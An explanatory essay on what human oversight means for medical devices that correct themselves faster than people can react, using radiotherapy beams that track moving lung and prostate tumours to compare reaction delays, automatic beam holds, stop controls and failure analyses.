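# Human Oversight of Medical Devices That Act Faster Than People Can React

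## What does it mean to oversee a medical device that corrects itself?

Some medical devices measure a change in the patient and adjust the treatment without anyone stepping in. Insulin pumps with glucose sensors do this over minutes, and implanted defibrillators do it over seconds. Automated anaesthesia, some brain stimulators and some radiotherapy machines work the same way. Hospitals and regulators generally expect someone to oversee such a device, but it is less clear what that person can do when the device completes a correction before anyone could have noticed the need for it.

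Radiotherapy for a lung tumour shows the difficulty, because the tumour moves with every breath. *The first patient treatment of electromagnetic-guided real time adaptive radiotherapy* (2016) describes an 80-year-old man with a single secondary tumour in the lower left lung. He was the first patient in a trial of a beam that follows this movement. The trial treated 17 patients, and Booth, Caillet and colleagues reported the results in *MLC tracking for lung SABR is feasible* (2020). Doctors implanted two or three small transponders near each tumour. The transponders transmitted their position 25 times a second, and software kept moving a set of metal leaves so that the opening for the beam followed the tumour. Delivery took eight minutes on average, which comes to about 12,000 position readings.

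The radiographer, who operates the machine, spends those minutes outside the room. Misher explains in *Why do the therapists leave the room during radiation treatments?* that staff who stayed in for every patient would receive a dangerous dose of radiation. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Radiotherapy treatment* describes the usual arrangement, in which radiographers use cameras and an intercom to monitor the patient, and can switch the machine off and go in if the patient moves or calls out. They can see a coughing fit on the screen, but not that one leaf reached its place a fraction of a second late.

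### The treatment and the people

The machine is a linear accelerator, which produces a beam of high-energy x-rays and turns around the patient so that the dose builds up where the beams cross. The movable leaves form the multileaf collimator (MLC), which shapes the beam. A treatment plan specifies the beam's angles and shapes and the dose, measured in grays (Gy). Patients receive the dose in sessions called fractions, and a course can run from one session to six weeks of daily sessions, according to Cancer Research UK's *The people that make radiotherapy possible* (2018). Most patients in the lung trial had 48 Gy in four fractions.

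Several professions share the work. In Britain, a dosimetrist designs the plan from the patient's scans and a clinical oncologist approves it before use, as Radiotherapy UK's *Introduction to your treatment team* explains. Medical physicists test the machine and its software and check that it can deliver the plan. Therapeutic radiographers (called radiation therapists in some countries) position the patient, take the day's images and run the treatment. These roles can change. The Royal Marsden's *Q&A with Dr Helen McNair, Lead Research Therapeutic Radiographer* reports that, after a training programme, radiographers there now use the MR Linac, an accelerator with a built-in MRI scanner, to treat patients without an oncologist present.

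Because tumours move and patient positioning is imperfect, planners also irradiate a margin of tissue around the tumour. For an ordinary lung plan, they outline everywhere the tumour goes during a breath and then add a margin, which was 5 mm in this trial. For tracking, they outlined the tumour at one point in the breath and added the same 5 mm. This reduced the treated volume by 26% on average and modestly reduced the average dose to the lungs, from 2.91 to 2.64 Gy.

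The trial's motion records suggest that the older method, with its fixed beam, does not leave people more in charge. Booth and colleagues calculated how often the tumour would have strayed outside the margin of the ordinary plan. The average was only 3.3% of the time in the head-to-foot direction, but on one patient's worst day it was nearly a third of the time. Conventional delivery of this treatment does not monitor the tumour while the beam is on, so nobody would have discovered the miss, and the realistic alternative to a self-correcting beam was often no correction.

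### The closed loop

In closed-loop control, a device repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts its own action. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues, 2019) describes the medical version. In anaesthesia, a clinician sets a target depth of unconsciousness, and a sensor measures the brain's electrical activity. A control algorithm compares the reading with the target and computes a correction, which an actuator, here a drug pump, carries out. The sensor then measures the patient's response to the drug, and the cycle repeats.

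Keall, Poulsen and Booth, in *See, Think, Act*, divide a tracking beam's work into the three stages of their title, by analogy with driverless cars. A commercial system that Haraldsson, Pommer and colleagues (2026), in *Commissioning and clinical implementation of an MLC tracking system*, brought into use in Sweden shows what happens at each stage for a lung tumour:

1. X-ray images, up to six in each turn of the machine, locate the tumour. Between images, infrared sensors follow the patient's breathing.
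2. A correlation model estimates where the tumour is from how the patient is breathing, and the software updates this model whenever a new x-ray arrives.
3. A prediction model forecasts the tumour's position slightly ahead, because the hardware needs time to respond (about 630 milliseconds in the team's one measurement, which they made in another mode of the machine).
4. The leaves, and the heavier jaws that bound the beam, move to the forecast position.

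Khodaei and colleagues see little difference in principle between this kind of loop and a clinician adjusting a pump by hand, except that the clinician can now concentrate on goals and results. That seems fair for anaesthesia, because anaesthetists could do the pump's job and used to do it themselves. But no radiographer ever reshaped a beam by hand in time with a patient's breathing, so there is no manual skill to fall back on when tracking fails.

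The two loops also differ in whether their sensor readings can show an error. An anaesthetic drug changes what the sensor measures, so too much of it will show up in the readings, though perhaps late. A tracking beam does not affect the tumour's motion, so the transponders would give the same readings whether or not the leaves were following the tumour correctly. Checking this requires comparing the leaves' positions with the tumour's. Even a perfect match would confirm only that the beam was in the right position. When Keall and colleagues surveyed the field, clinical systems corrected for the target's position, but methods for calculating the accumulating dose during treatment were still experimental.

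### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of autonomy

The common terms for a person's role in an automated system come largely from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called a robotic weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it could deliver force only on a human command, "human-on-the-loop" if an operator could override it, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it needed no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) uses the terms in a broader sense that suits medicine. A person is in the loop when directly involved in a process, on the loop when overseeing an otherwise automated one, and out of the loop when absent from it.

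A radiographer treating a lung patient occupies all of these positions at once. The radiographer is in the loop when the beam starts, because it cannot start without their action. While the beam is on, they are on the loop, because they watch it and may stop it. They are out of the loop for any single movement of a leaf. Whether the human is in the loop of a tracking machine therefore depends on which action is meant.

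Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a finer scale for medical robots, with six levels of autonomy modeled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Remotely operated surgical robot |
| 1, robot assistance | The person has continuous control; the robot guides or steadies | Leg device with balance control |
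| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a task; the robot performs it while the person monitors | Robot that sews a suture where the surgeon indicates |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the person selects or approves one | Powered leg that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | "Robotic resident" under an attending surgeon |
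| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation | None; science fiction in 2017 |

Tumour tracking fits level 2 best, because people choose the task and start it, and the machine performs it. Yang and colleagues describe the surgeon at that level as intervening "as needed", but a fast machine may not leave time for that. The scale ranks devices by who decides what, not by how long a person has to object. A level 4 robot that cut slowly and paused before each incision might be easier to oversee than a level 1 leg device that corrects a stumble before the wearer feels it.

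Yang and colleagues also wrote that the risk of harmful malfunction will rise with "decreasing human oversight" and increasing robotic decision-making. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, objected to the phrasing, arguing that more autonomy does not mean less oversight because people still prepare and position the patient, choose the robot's task and trajectory, and configure the machine. They are right that the human work remains, and their list covers most of what radiotherapy staff do. But most of that work happens before the robot acts. Positioning a patient well prevents some errors but does not let anyone correct one that arises a minute later. They acknowledge in the introduction that systems with direct control over the world can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

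### A test for meaningful oversight

Judging whether oversight is effective takes more than counting the people present or naming their position. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power (an available action that makes a real difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and effectiveness as a matter of degree.

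For fast medical devices a slightly different division is more useful. Oversight is meaningful here if the person has five things:

- information about what matters in the patient and the device;
- enough understanding to interpret it;
- time to act before the harm is done;
- the means to change the outcome;
- the authority to use them.

Information and understanding together make up epistemic access, and a person can have the first without the second, as when a screen displays a number they cannot interpret. Having the means to act corresponds to causal power. Authority appears in the European Union's AI Act. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, notes that the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The list leaves out self-control and good intentions only because it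 assumes the most favourable case, an alert and well-meaning radiographer. Whether people stay alert through hours of uneventful watching is a separate, empirical question.

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that can undermine an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an override is available for only a split second. They also imagine a worker who reflexively hits the stop button on a factory robot about to injure someone, and they count that as a real decision. So oversight doesn't require time to deliberate, as long as the person can react before the harm occurs. They use the name "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A working stop button is also a pseudo-option against an error that is over before anyone can press it.

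The same person can pass the test for one hazard and fail it for another, so any claim that a device is "under human oversight" needs to name the hazard. If the patient begins to sit up, the radiographer can see it, knows what it means, has a second or more to react, and has both a switch and permission to use it. If the prediction model mispredicts one breath and the beam hits healthy lung for 300 milliseconds, the radiographer has the same switch and permission but lacks the information and time to use them.

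### Before, during and after

Langer and colleagues report a distinction between measures at design time, at run time and at inspection time. In one patient's treatment, this means people can act before delivery, during it and afterwards. The AI Act's oversight provisions concern the period of use, and participants in the seminar that Langer and colleagues document defined oversight as typically a run-time activity. With a fast device, however, people can do less during delivery than before or after it.

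Before delivery, people choose which patients are suitable, draw the margin, approve the plan and set the conditions under which the machine must pause. For prostate treatments, the Swedish team set limits of 3 mm on the model's estimate of its error and 20 mm on the target's distance from its planned position, with an automatic pause to follow after 25 seconds plus the wait for the next x-ray. In the Australian lung trial, each patient had a second approved plan that did not use tracking, in case tracking was unavailable or failed.

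During treatment, staff watch, talk to the patient and can interrupt the machine. Afterwards, the records allow a check that nobody could have made in real time. Booth and colleagues combined the transponder readings with the machine's logs of leaf positions to reconstruct the dose each tumour received. With tracking, the minimum dose to 95% of the tumour's volume was on average within 0.1% of the planned dose, compared with 1.2% below it without tracking. Tracking also tended to produce a small hot spot in the middle of the tumour.

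Such a finding can help the patient more when the treatment is divided into more sessions, called fractions. After the first of four sessions, clinicians can still adjust the remaining three, but after a single-session treatment, the inspection can help only future patients.

### Fixed algorithms and learned components

Many closed-loop devices contain no machine learning. The commonest industrial controller, which insulin systems also use, is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If *e* is the gap between the measurement and the target, the controller's output *u* at time *t* is

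*u*(*t*) = *k* [ *e*(*t*) + (1/*T*ᵢ) ∫ *e* d*t* + *T*d · d*e*/d*t* ]

The terms respond to the present gap, the gap accumulated so far and how fast the gap is changing. Designers usually fix the three constants *k*, *T*ᵢ and *T*d in advance. Khodaei and colleagues also describe a more elaborate method, model predictive control. At each step, it uses a model of the patient to find the best sequence of future actions within set limits, carries out only the first, then measures again and recalculates. Its rule is just as fixed, as long as the model, the limits and the definition of "best" stay the same.

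A learned component, such as a neural network that finds a tumour in an x-ray image, takes its behaviour from data. This changes little for the person at the screen during treatment, since nobody can follow the calculations of a neural network or a PID controller at 25 readings a second. It mainly affects the people who act before and after treatment. An engineer can use the equation above to work out what a PID controller will do for any given sequence of gaps, although how a particular patient's body will react remains uncertain. For a neural network, the main evidence is its performance on test cases, so those who approve its use must also judge whether the patient on the couch resembles the patients in the test.

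Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch point out that devices that rely on machine learning may also change how they function over their lifetime, whereas existing law addresses the risks present when a device enters the market. This is not a problem if the manufacturer has frozen the network, but after retraining, a physicist's experience with last year's version may no longer apply.

The distinction between fixed and learned is less clear in practice than these examples imply. The correlation model in the Swedish machine has a set form, but the software refits it to the patient's breathing throughout the session, so no one has approved its exact state at any given moment. The staff deal with this by checking the model's results. With each new x-ray, the machine compares the tumour's predicted position with its measured one, and for lung treatments Haraldsson and colleagues set the permitted difference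 at 3 mm.

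## Can a person react in time when a radiotherapy beam follows a moving tumour?

A person cannot react in time if the tumour moves with breathing. Switching a beam off by hand takes about 0.6 seconds, and in that time a lung tumour with a large breathing motion can travel 9 mm. If the target is a prostate drifting by a millimetre a minute, a person has plenty of time, as long as the drift is visible on the screen. The outcome depends on how fast the error grows compared with the combined delay of the person and the equipment. Physicists have measured most of those delays.

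### Finding the tumour

A tracking system can respond to a movement only after its sensor registers it, and sensors vary widely in speed. The transponders in the Australian lung trial gave readings 25 times a second. In *Real-time high spatial resolution dose verification in stereotactic motion adaptive arc radiotherapy*, Duncan, Newall and colleagues (2018) put the delay between when such transponders detect a movement and when the leaves move at about 230 milliseconds. They attribute the delay to computing time and the limited speed of the leaves.

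Locating the tumour by X-ray is slower because the images come further apart. The Swedish machine needs at least two seconds between images, and during the first prostate treatment there it took one every four seconds on average. In lung treatments, breathing sensors supply data between images, but prostate treatments have no such data, so the beam stays aimed at the last measured position until the next image arrives. The 630 milliseconds that Haraldsson and colleagues measured run from the image to the end of the jaw movement, but they point out that the longest real delay in this mode is the wait between images. A prostate that shifts just after an image could be out of place for several seconds before the next image shows it.

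An MRI scanner built into the accelerator can film the tumour itself without extra radiation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Recent technical advancements and clinical applications of MR-guided radiotherapy in lung cancer* that the software on one such machine, the Elekta Unity, alternates between two slices through the tumour and needs 340 milliseconds for the pair. They put the current tracking delay on MR-guided machines at 300 to 350 milliseconds. The goal is 150 milliseconds, which would let planners safely drop the extra margin for breathing when the machine treats while rotating.

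Many clinics instead use cameras that follow the patient's skin. These systems are quick, but they track the tumour only indirectly. The chest can return to exactly the right height while the tumour is still out of position.

### Predicting where it will be

Breathing is regular enough for software to forecast. Duncan and colleagues compared two ways of driving the leaves. The passive version sends them to where the transponders last located the tumour, so the beam lags by 230 milliseconds. The predictive version uses recent motion to estimate where the tumour will be 230 milliseconds from now and sends the leaves there, which nearly removes the lag. The team measured the effect of tracking on the dose by putting a radiation detector on a platform that replayed the lung motion of three patients. Without tracking, the motion blurred the edge of the dose by nearly 2 mm, and tracking removed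 about 80% of the blur.

Borman, Uijtewaal and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of motion-compensated volumetric modulated arc radiotherapy on an MR-linac*, used a very simple prediction method, linear regression, to compensate for a leaf delay of 100 milliseconds. They delivered the plans of eight lung patients to a detector on a moving platform and measured how many points received a dose within 2% or 2 mm of the plan. When the platform reproduced the patients' breathing motion, tracking raised the share of points that met this criterion from 79% to 94%, about the same as when nothing moved. The software received the platform's position directly, so the test did not include any error in reading an MRI image. The tracking software is a research version that hospitals cannot yet use on patients.

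*The role of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy clinical practice* (Landry, Kurz and Traverso, 2023) reports that long short-term memory networks, which are neural networks designed for sequences, have forecast tumour motion better than methods without AI. The choice of method makes little difference to the person at the screen, because every method extrapolates from the recent past and so cannot predict a cough.

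The hidden delay comes back when the tumour moves suddenly. *Clinical implementation and patient-specific quality assurance solutions for real-time target tracking* notes that Synchrony, the Swedish hospital's tracking system, may lag slightly when a patient coughs or bowel gas pushes the prostate. The software handles these movements worst, but a radiographer watching the treatment cannot make up for the lag, because they get no more warning of a cough than the software does and react more slowly.

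### Moving the beam or switching it off

A radiotherapy beam can follow a moving tumour in several ways. The CyberKnife moves an accelerator on a robot arm, while a gimbaled machine such as the Vero tilts the radiation source. Multileaf collimator (MLC) tracking uses movable leaves to reshape the beam's opening instead of redirecting the source. *AAPM Task Group 264* (Keall, Sawant and colleagues, 2021), the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's guidance on MLC tracking, describes robotic and gimbaled tracking as clinically established. MLC tracking was first used on patients only in 2013, but it could spread more widely because most radiotherapy machines already have the leaves.

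The hardware also limits how precisely the beam can follow the tumour. The leaves on the Swedish machine are 6.25 mm wide and each is either open or shut, so they cannot correct a sideways offset of less than half a leaf. None of these designs makes the beam easier to oversee by eye. A radiographer may see a robot arm moving on camera, but cannot judge from the picture whether it is 3 mm off.

Gating instead keeps the beam's aim fixed and delivers radiation only while the tumour, or the patient's surface, is inside a set window. A system that follows implanted markers with the accelerator's ordinary x-ray equipment typically uses a window of ±2 mm where MLC tracking is unavailable, according to *The Kilovoltage Intrafraction Monitoring Real-Time Prostate Cancer Image Guided Radiation Therapy Technology*. Automatic gating can be fast. In *Efficient EPID-based quality assurance of beam time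 delay for respiratory-gated radiotherapy*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved a cube containing a metal ball at 24 mm per second and used x-ray images to find how far past the window's edge it was when the beam stopped. Dividing that distance by the speed gave delays of 98 milliseconds for a camera system called Catalyst and about 120 for two versions of another, AlignRT. Switching the beam back on took between 92 and 303 milliseconds, but a late start only makes treatment take longer.

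Prediction can reduce the average delay to almost zero here too. Smith, St-Aubin and Hyer (2025) tested the Unity's automatic gating with four breathing patterns in *Commissioning of a motion management system for a 1.5T Elekta Unity MR-Linac*. The mean delay ranged from 7.9 milliseconds down to minus 21.7, where a negative delay means that the beam changed state slightly before the target crossed the boundary. Individual delays varied more, with 95% within 188 milliseconds.

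Gating lengthens treatment because the beam is off for part of the session. Landry and colleagues cite gated treatments in which the beam was on for as little as 20% of the session. *Log file-based patient-specific quality assurance for MR-guided radiation therapy* (Yuan, Cheung and Lee, 2026), a study from Hong Kong, reports average beam-on shares of 94% for the pelvis, 79% for the abdomen and 37% for the chest, though the chest figure is based on only two plans. Borman and colleagues estimated that tracking would cut the median delivery time by 45% compared with gating, but they also changed the delivery technique, so the reduction is not due to tracking alone.

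Gating has one clear advantage for oversight. When the system loses the tumour, it can leave the beam off, and the staff can see that it is off. If a tracking system loses the tumour without detecting the loss, it keeps treating, and the staff see nothing wrong in the room.

### How the machine checks itself

Tracking systems therefore need their own tests for when to stop. Besides the limit on the model's estimated error, the Swedish team set a 3 mm limit on any change in the distance between a prostate patient's implanted markers. Such a change can mean that a marker has moved or that the software has misidentified something else as a marker.

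The error estimate was a rough guide. In tests that replayed the prostate motion of nine patients, it correlated only moderately with the true error (0.49 on average) and was too low 31% of the time. This did little harm in the tests because the true errors were small, with 95% of them below 1.8 mm. But the estimate comes from the same model that the radiographer would be using it to check, so a low number on the screen can be falsely reassuring.

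The Unity holds the beam when the MRI picture is poor, the motion no longer fits the prediction, or the target has left its permitted region. Yuan and colleagues found that the machine's delivery log shows that a hold occurred but not why, so someone has to look up the cause in a separate audit log. Anyone reviewing the treatment needs to know the cause because a blurred picture calls for a different remedy from a patient who has slid down the couch.

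### Noticing, deciding, pressing

Some patients still depend on a person to stop the beam. The Unity's older monitoring mode shows the target, but staff must watch it and interrupt the treatment by hand. The Ethos and Halcyon, two ring-shaped accelerators, cannot receive a stop signal from any of the available camera systems, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Daily quality assurance, system and procedure-specific commissioning of a bore-based optical surface*. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, therapists use these machines to treat cancer of the left breast while the patient holds a deep breath, which moves the heart away from the beam. If the patient breathes out, a therapist has to stop the radiation.

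The response has four parts, and the machine carries out only the last. First, the person has to notice that the patient has moved. In *Cross-Vendor Comparison of Beam Hold Duration (Latency)*, a 2025 conference talk, hospital physicist Naylor says a patient probably needs to move a few centimetres before anyone sees it on an ordinary camera picture. A surface-monitoring system shows movements of millimetres, which helps a great deal, but its display can lag. When Naylor tested one Catalyst system, the graph took a few seconds to refresh, so the screen still showed the patient in position after the system had cut the beam. A therapist relying on that graph to stop the beam by hand would start seconds late.

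The person then has to decide whether to stop the beam, because a cough may pass before the next breath and stopping for every twitch would lengthen the treatment. None of the measurements isolates this step. It probably varies more than the others, since a therapist told to press a button at a signal has nothing to decide. For pressing the button, Naylor gives an average reaction time of about 500 milliseconds, with a wide spread, and expects longer times in a busy clinic. The accelerator then takes about 38 milliseconds to shut off, so a quicker switch would save almost no time.

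Li and colleagues timed the whole sequence. They put a model leg on a platform that replayed a typical patient's breath-holds, and a therapist watched the surface readings and controlled the beam by hand. Comparing the records of the camera system with those of the accelerator gave the time between the end of each breath-hold and the end of the beam. On an Ethos, the average over nine breath-holds was 0.60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.22. On the Halcyon it was 0.61 seconds over six breath-holds, with a standard deviation of 0.04. (The Halcyon test had nine, but in three of them the beam finished before the breath-hold did.)

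Fifteen breath-holds is a small sample, but the mismatch between the clocks is a bigger problem. The camera system's clock and the accelerator's differed by about 100 milliseconds, and by 300 at most. An offset between clocks shifts every measurement in the same direction, so repeating the test wouldn't average it out. If the offset was 100 milliseconds, the true figure would be 0.5 or 0.7 seconds. If it was 300, the true figure would be 0.3 or 0.9.

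The conditions also made it easier to react quickly. The therapist knew that each breath-hold would end and was waiting to respond. The same trace also kept repeating, and a person can learn its rhythm. A radiographer twenty minutes into a quiet afternoon would not have that help. However, a person who controls the event can avoid the delay altogether. Li and colleagues suggest turning the beam off before telling the patient to breathe out.

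Automatic systems are not always faster than people. Naylor measured the time from a patient-like movement to the end of the beam for the main camera systems on the market:

| System and accelerator | Machines tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlignRT on Varian TrueBeam | 4 | 121 ms |
| Catalyst on Elekta Versa | 1 | 138 ms |
| ExacTrac Dynamic on Elekta Versa | 3 | 261 ms |
| Identify on Varian TrueBeam | 2 | 402 ms |
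| Catalyst on Varian TrueBeam | 1 | 629 ms |

The two Catalyst results are hard to reconcile with each other, or with the 98 milliseconds that Yao and colleagues found. Naylor suspects that settings explain the differences, in particular one that averages the patient's surface over the previous four seconds. The table covers few machines, and the ExacTrac was measured by a different method, so it is a poor guide to which product to buy. It does show that a hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's figure for the delay. Naylor's slides give that figure for the ExacTrac as 50 milliseconds, a fifth of the measured delay, apparently because it counts only the time between camera frames.

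Even the slow systems have an advantage over a person because they respond to every excursion. Naylor advises always leaving automatic beam hold switched on.

### What a delay means in millimetres

Suppose a tumour moves back and forth as *A* sin(2π*t*/*T*), where *A* is the distance from the middle to either end and *T* is the time for one breath. A beam that follows with a delay τ is where the tumour was τ seconds ago. The gap between them is

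*A* sin(2π*t*/*T*) − *A* sin(2π(*t* − τ)/*T*) = 2*A* sin(πτ/*T*) cos(2π*t*/*T* − πτ/*T*)

The cosine never exceeds 1, so the largest gap is 2*A* sin(πτ/*T*). With *A* = 10 mm and a breath every four seconds, the largest gap is about 1.6 mm for a delay of 0.1 seconds, 4.7 mm for 0.3 seconds and 9.1 mm for 0.6 seconds. An *A* of 10 mm is a large motion, equal to 20 mm from end to end. Borman and colleagues recorded the breathing of eight patients, whose tumours moved between 3 and 11 mm from end to end, so the last column below is closer to an ordinary case.

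| Response, without prediction | Delay | Largest error, *A* = 10 mm | Largest error, *A* = 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic beam-off, Catalyst (Yao and colleagues) | 98 ms | 1.5 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Automatic beam-off, AlignRT (Yao and colleagues) | 120 ms | 1.9 mm | 0.9 mm |
| Leaves following transponders (Duncan and colleagues) | 230 ms | 3.6 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Leaves following MRI (Ma and colleagues) | 300–350 ms | 4.7–5.4 mm | 2.3–2.7 mm |
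| Person pressing beam-off (Li and colleagues) | 600 ms | 9.1 mm | 4.5 mm |

A stationary beam aimed at the middle of the motion is off by at most *A*. By the same formula, following the tumour stops being worthwhile when the delay exceeds a sixth of a breath, because the maximum error is then larger than *A*. For a four-second breath the limit is 0.67 seconds, so even if a radiographer could steer the beam by hand, reacting to each movement, they would do barely better than if they left it still.

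Nobody steers beams by hand. A person could in principle gate one, turning it on and off as the tumour enters and leaves a set window, but their reaction time would cause large errors here too. Suppose the tumour makes the same large motion and the window covers the last 3 mm of breathing out, where the tumour lingers. It would be inside the window for about one second of each four-second breath. An automatic system with a 120-millisecond delay would stop the beam when the tumour was about 1.5 mm past the edge of the window. A person reacting after 0.6 seconds would stop it at nearly 9 mm. They would also start it 0.6 seconds late, so more than half of each burst would fall outside the window. Some people could do better by anticipating the rhythm, as software does, but they would have to keep it up for a whole treatment and would still miss the irregular breaths.

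A slow reaction matters much less when the patient is holding their breath. Naylor estimates that the chest surface falls back at about 4 mm per second when a patient lets go, or 2.4 mm in 0.6 seconds. According to the talk, American guidance on surface monitoring allows up to a second for breast treatment in a breath-hold, while European guidance recommends 200 milliseconds when the beam is gated to free breathing. A therapist who takes 0.6 seconds is within the American limit but three times too slow for the European one. The manual method at Memorial Sloan Kettering is therefore defensible for the patients it serves, but would not be for a lung tumour in free breathing.

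### Errors slow enough to catch

The prostate barely moves with breathing, but it drifts as the bladder fills and muscles relax. *First experimental demonstration of magnetic resonance-guided multileaf collimator tracking for (ultra-)hypofractionated prostate* (Uijtewaal, Borman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the prostate had moved more than 2 mm after ten minutes in 72% of cases, and more than 5 mm in 17%.

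Uijtewaal and colleagues found that a slow tracking method worked about as well as a fast one when the target moved slowly and steadily. Their target moved at 0.9 mm per minute during a 13-minute treatment. The fast method used quick MRI slices and had a signal delay of 0.6 seconds, much like a person's. The slow method used full three-dimensional images and had a delay of 6.3 seconds. Only 21% of measuring points matched the plan without tracking, compared with 89% with the fast method and 91% with the slow one. The longer delay made little difference because the target moved less than a tenth of a millimetre in 6.3 seconds. The researchers did not use prediction, partly because prostate motion is too irregular to forecast. They tested a simple model target rather than a patient, and it did not turn or change shape.

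A person could make corrections every one to three minutes, which Uijtewaal and colleagues note can be enough. On the Unity, staff can respond to a lasting drift with a "baseline shift", the manufacturer's term for sending the average displacement to the planning system and moving the beam openings to match. Two prostate treatments in the Hong Kong series of 66 plans needed a baseline shift.

A misidentified marker is another error that lasts. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe this at the National Cancer Centre Singapore, where x-rays follow a gold marker and the machine fires a proton beam only while the marker is in place. When the software loses the marker, the box that surrounds it on the screen sweeps rapidly around the image, and the radiographer can select the marker again or pause and adjust the x-ray settings. The screen also shows a matching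 score, which has to stay above 30.

A radiographer who recognises a real problem may be able to stop the beam long before the software would, because the Swedish team set a 25-second wait before an automatic pause to avoid stopping for every passing bubble of gas. The error is harder to notice when the box settles on the wrong object, since the box makes no sweeping movement and the score may be good. The radiographer then has to know where the marker should be.

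### What the guidance asks of staff

Task Group 264's report is for hospitals introducing MLC tracking. It includes example worksheets for testing, a pathway for selecting patients and guidance on analysing possible failures in advance. Several members of the group, including Keall, disclosed patents or manufacturers' research funding connected with tracking. According to Haraldsson and colleagues' summary of the technical requirements, the position signal should be accurate to within 1 mm and arrive more than three times a second for breathing motion, and the whole system should ideally respond in under 500 milliseconds. Their own machine exceeded that limit by 130 milliseconds, which they accepted because the manufacturer allows 1.5 seconds and a prostate does not need a fast response. Judging by the worked example above, the same delay would be unacceptable for breathing motion unless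 the system predicted the movement.

Almost none of the duties the Swedish team drew from the guidance involve reacting to the beam. Before treating anyone, physicists added deliberate offsets to the motion to confirm that the system would detect them and pause. The team agreed on action thresholds and fallback procedures, and wrote rules for choosing patients. Lung patients, for instance, needed a tumour that showed clearly on the scan, with about 1 cm between it and critical tissue. Radiographers and nurses had two training sessions of two hours each, and physicists had one. An oncologist attended the setup before treatment. Each day, staff checked a new scan to confirm that the prostate was within 1 cm of its original position and that the markers had not moved.

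This seems the right place for the effort, which uses failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists everything that could go wrong, scores each item for how often it would happen, how bad it would be and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the scores to rank the risks. *Failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA)-based quality assurance for dynamic MLC tracking* describes how physicists applied this early on to a prototype that combined transponders with a moving MLC. The Singapore team's more recent analysis covers gating rather than tracking, but much of the work around the beam is similar.

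Koh and colleagues listed 96 possible failures. Three physicists scored all of them, and three radiation therapists scored the 47 that concerned treatment and the preceding feasibility test. The physicists gave their highest scores to irregular breathing (207 out of 1,000), a scan wrongly matched with the plan during a dose check (206), and a therapist's mistake in adding up how far the team had already shifted the patient (204). The remedies were patient education for irregular breathing and a second person's check for the other two, and neither requires fast reactions.

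The physicists and therapists disagreed most about how easily someone would detect a failure. For failures during treatment, the physicists' scores agreed well with each other (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement fell to 0.30 when the therapists' scores were included. Six raters are too few to establish who was right. But the therapists watch the screen, so a hospital that relies on them to notice a failure should find out whether they expect to notice it.

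### Does tracking help patients?

The dose measurements are good, and Booth and colleagues' lung trial showed the same in patients, but the evidence that patients do better is weaker. *Real-Time Dose-Guided Radiation Therapy* (Keall, El Naqa and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that real-time adaptation has halved side effects in prostate cancer. Real-time adaptation includes pausing the beam when the prostate moves, as well as MLC tracking. *Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence* (Srinivasan and Njeh, 2026), which covers adaptive radiotherapy more broadly, found reduced side effects in selected settings where teams had also reduced the margins, and little proof so far that patients live longer.

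For lung tumours, the encouraging results come largely from gated treatments. Ma and colleagues describe 64 patients whom one hospital treated on an MR-guided machine, adjusting the plan on the day when needed. After three years, 86% were alive without regrowth at the treated site, and none had had severe side effects. The study was retrospective and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much gating contributed.

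Margins with tracking are often as low as 2 to 3 mm, according to *Application of respiratory motion management technology for patients with lung cancer treated*. Smaller margins spare healthy tissue but give a person less time to react. At the drift speed that Uijtewaal and colleagues used, a prostate would take almost eight minutes to cross the 7 mm margin of the Swedish plans, and just over two minutes to cross a 2 mm one. An attentive radiographer could still react in two minutes, but would have less time if other errors had already used up part of the margin.

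Task Group 264 advises against cutting margins early, and the Swedish team used the same margins as for treatment without tracking. Keeping the margins unchanged gives up some of the benefit of tracking but protects against errors that neither the software nor the staff detect. The hospital is now recruiting patients for REMIND, a trial that grew out of the question of whether smaller margins are safe.

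## What can a stop control prevent?

A stop control can prevent only the harm that would have happened after the device stopped. That can be nearly all of the harm when a fault builds up over minutes, but it is usually none when the fault is over in a fraction of a second. Stopping also has to leave the patient better off, as it normally does with a radiotherapy beam but often does not with a ventilator.

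### Buttons, interlocks and pedals

The term "stop control" covers several mechanisms. A beam-off button stops the radiation but leaves the rest of the machine running, so staff can still read the screen and resume treatment. An emergency stop cuts the power, which also halts moving parts but makes restarting slower. An interlock automatically prevents or ends an action when a measurement is outside its permitted range. A hold-to-run control permits the action only while someone keeps a pedal or button pressed.

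Stop buttons do nothing until a person notices a fault and presses one. A hold-to-run control also stops the device if the operator faints or walks away, but an operator who hasn't noticed the fault will keep pressing it. An interlock acts without waiting for a person, but it responds only to what its designers chose to measure.

### The harm before the stop

For a fault that does harm at a steady rate, the basic relation is

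harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to press + time to halt)

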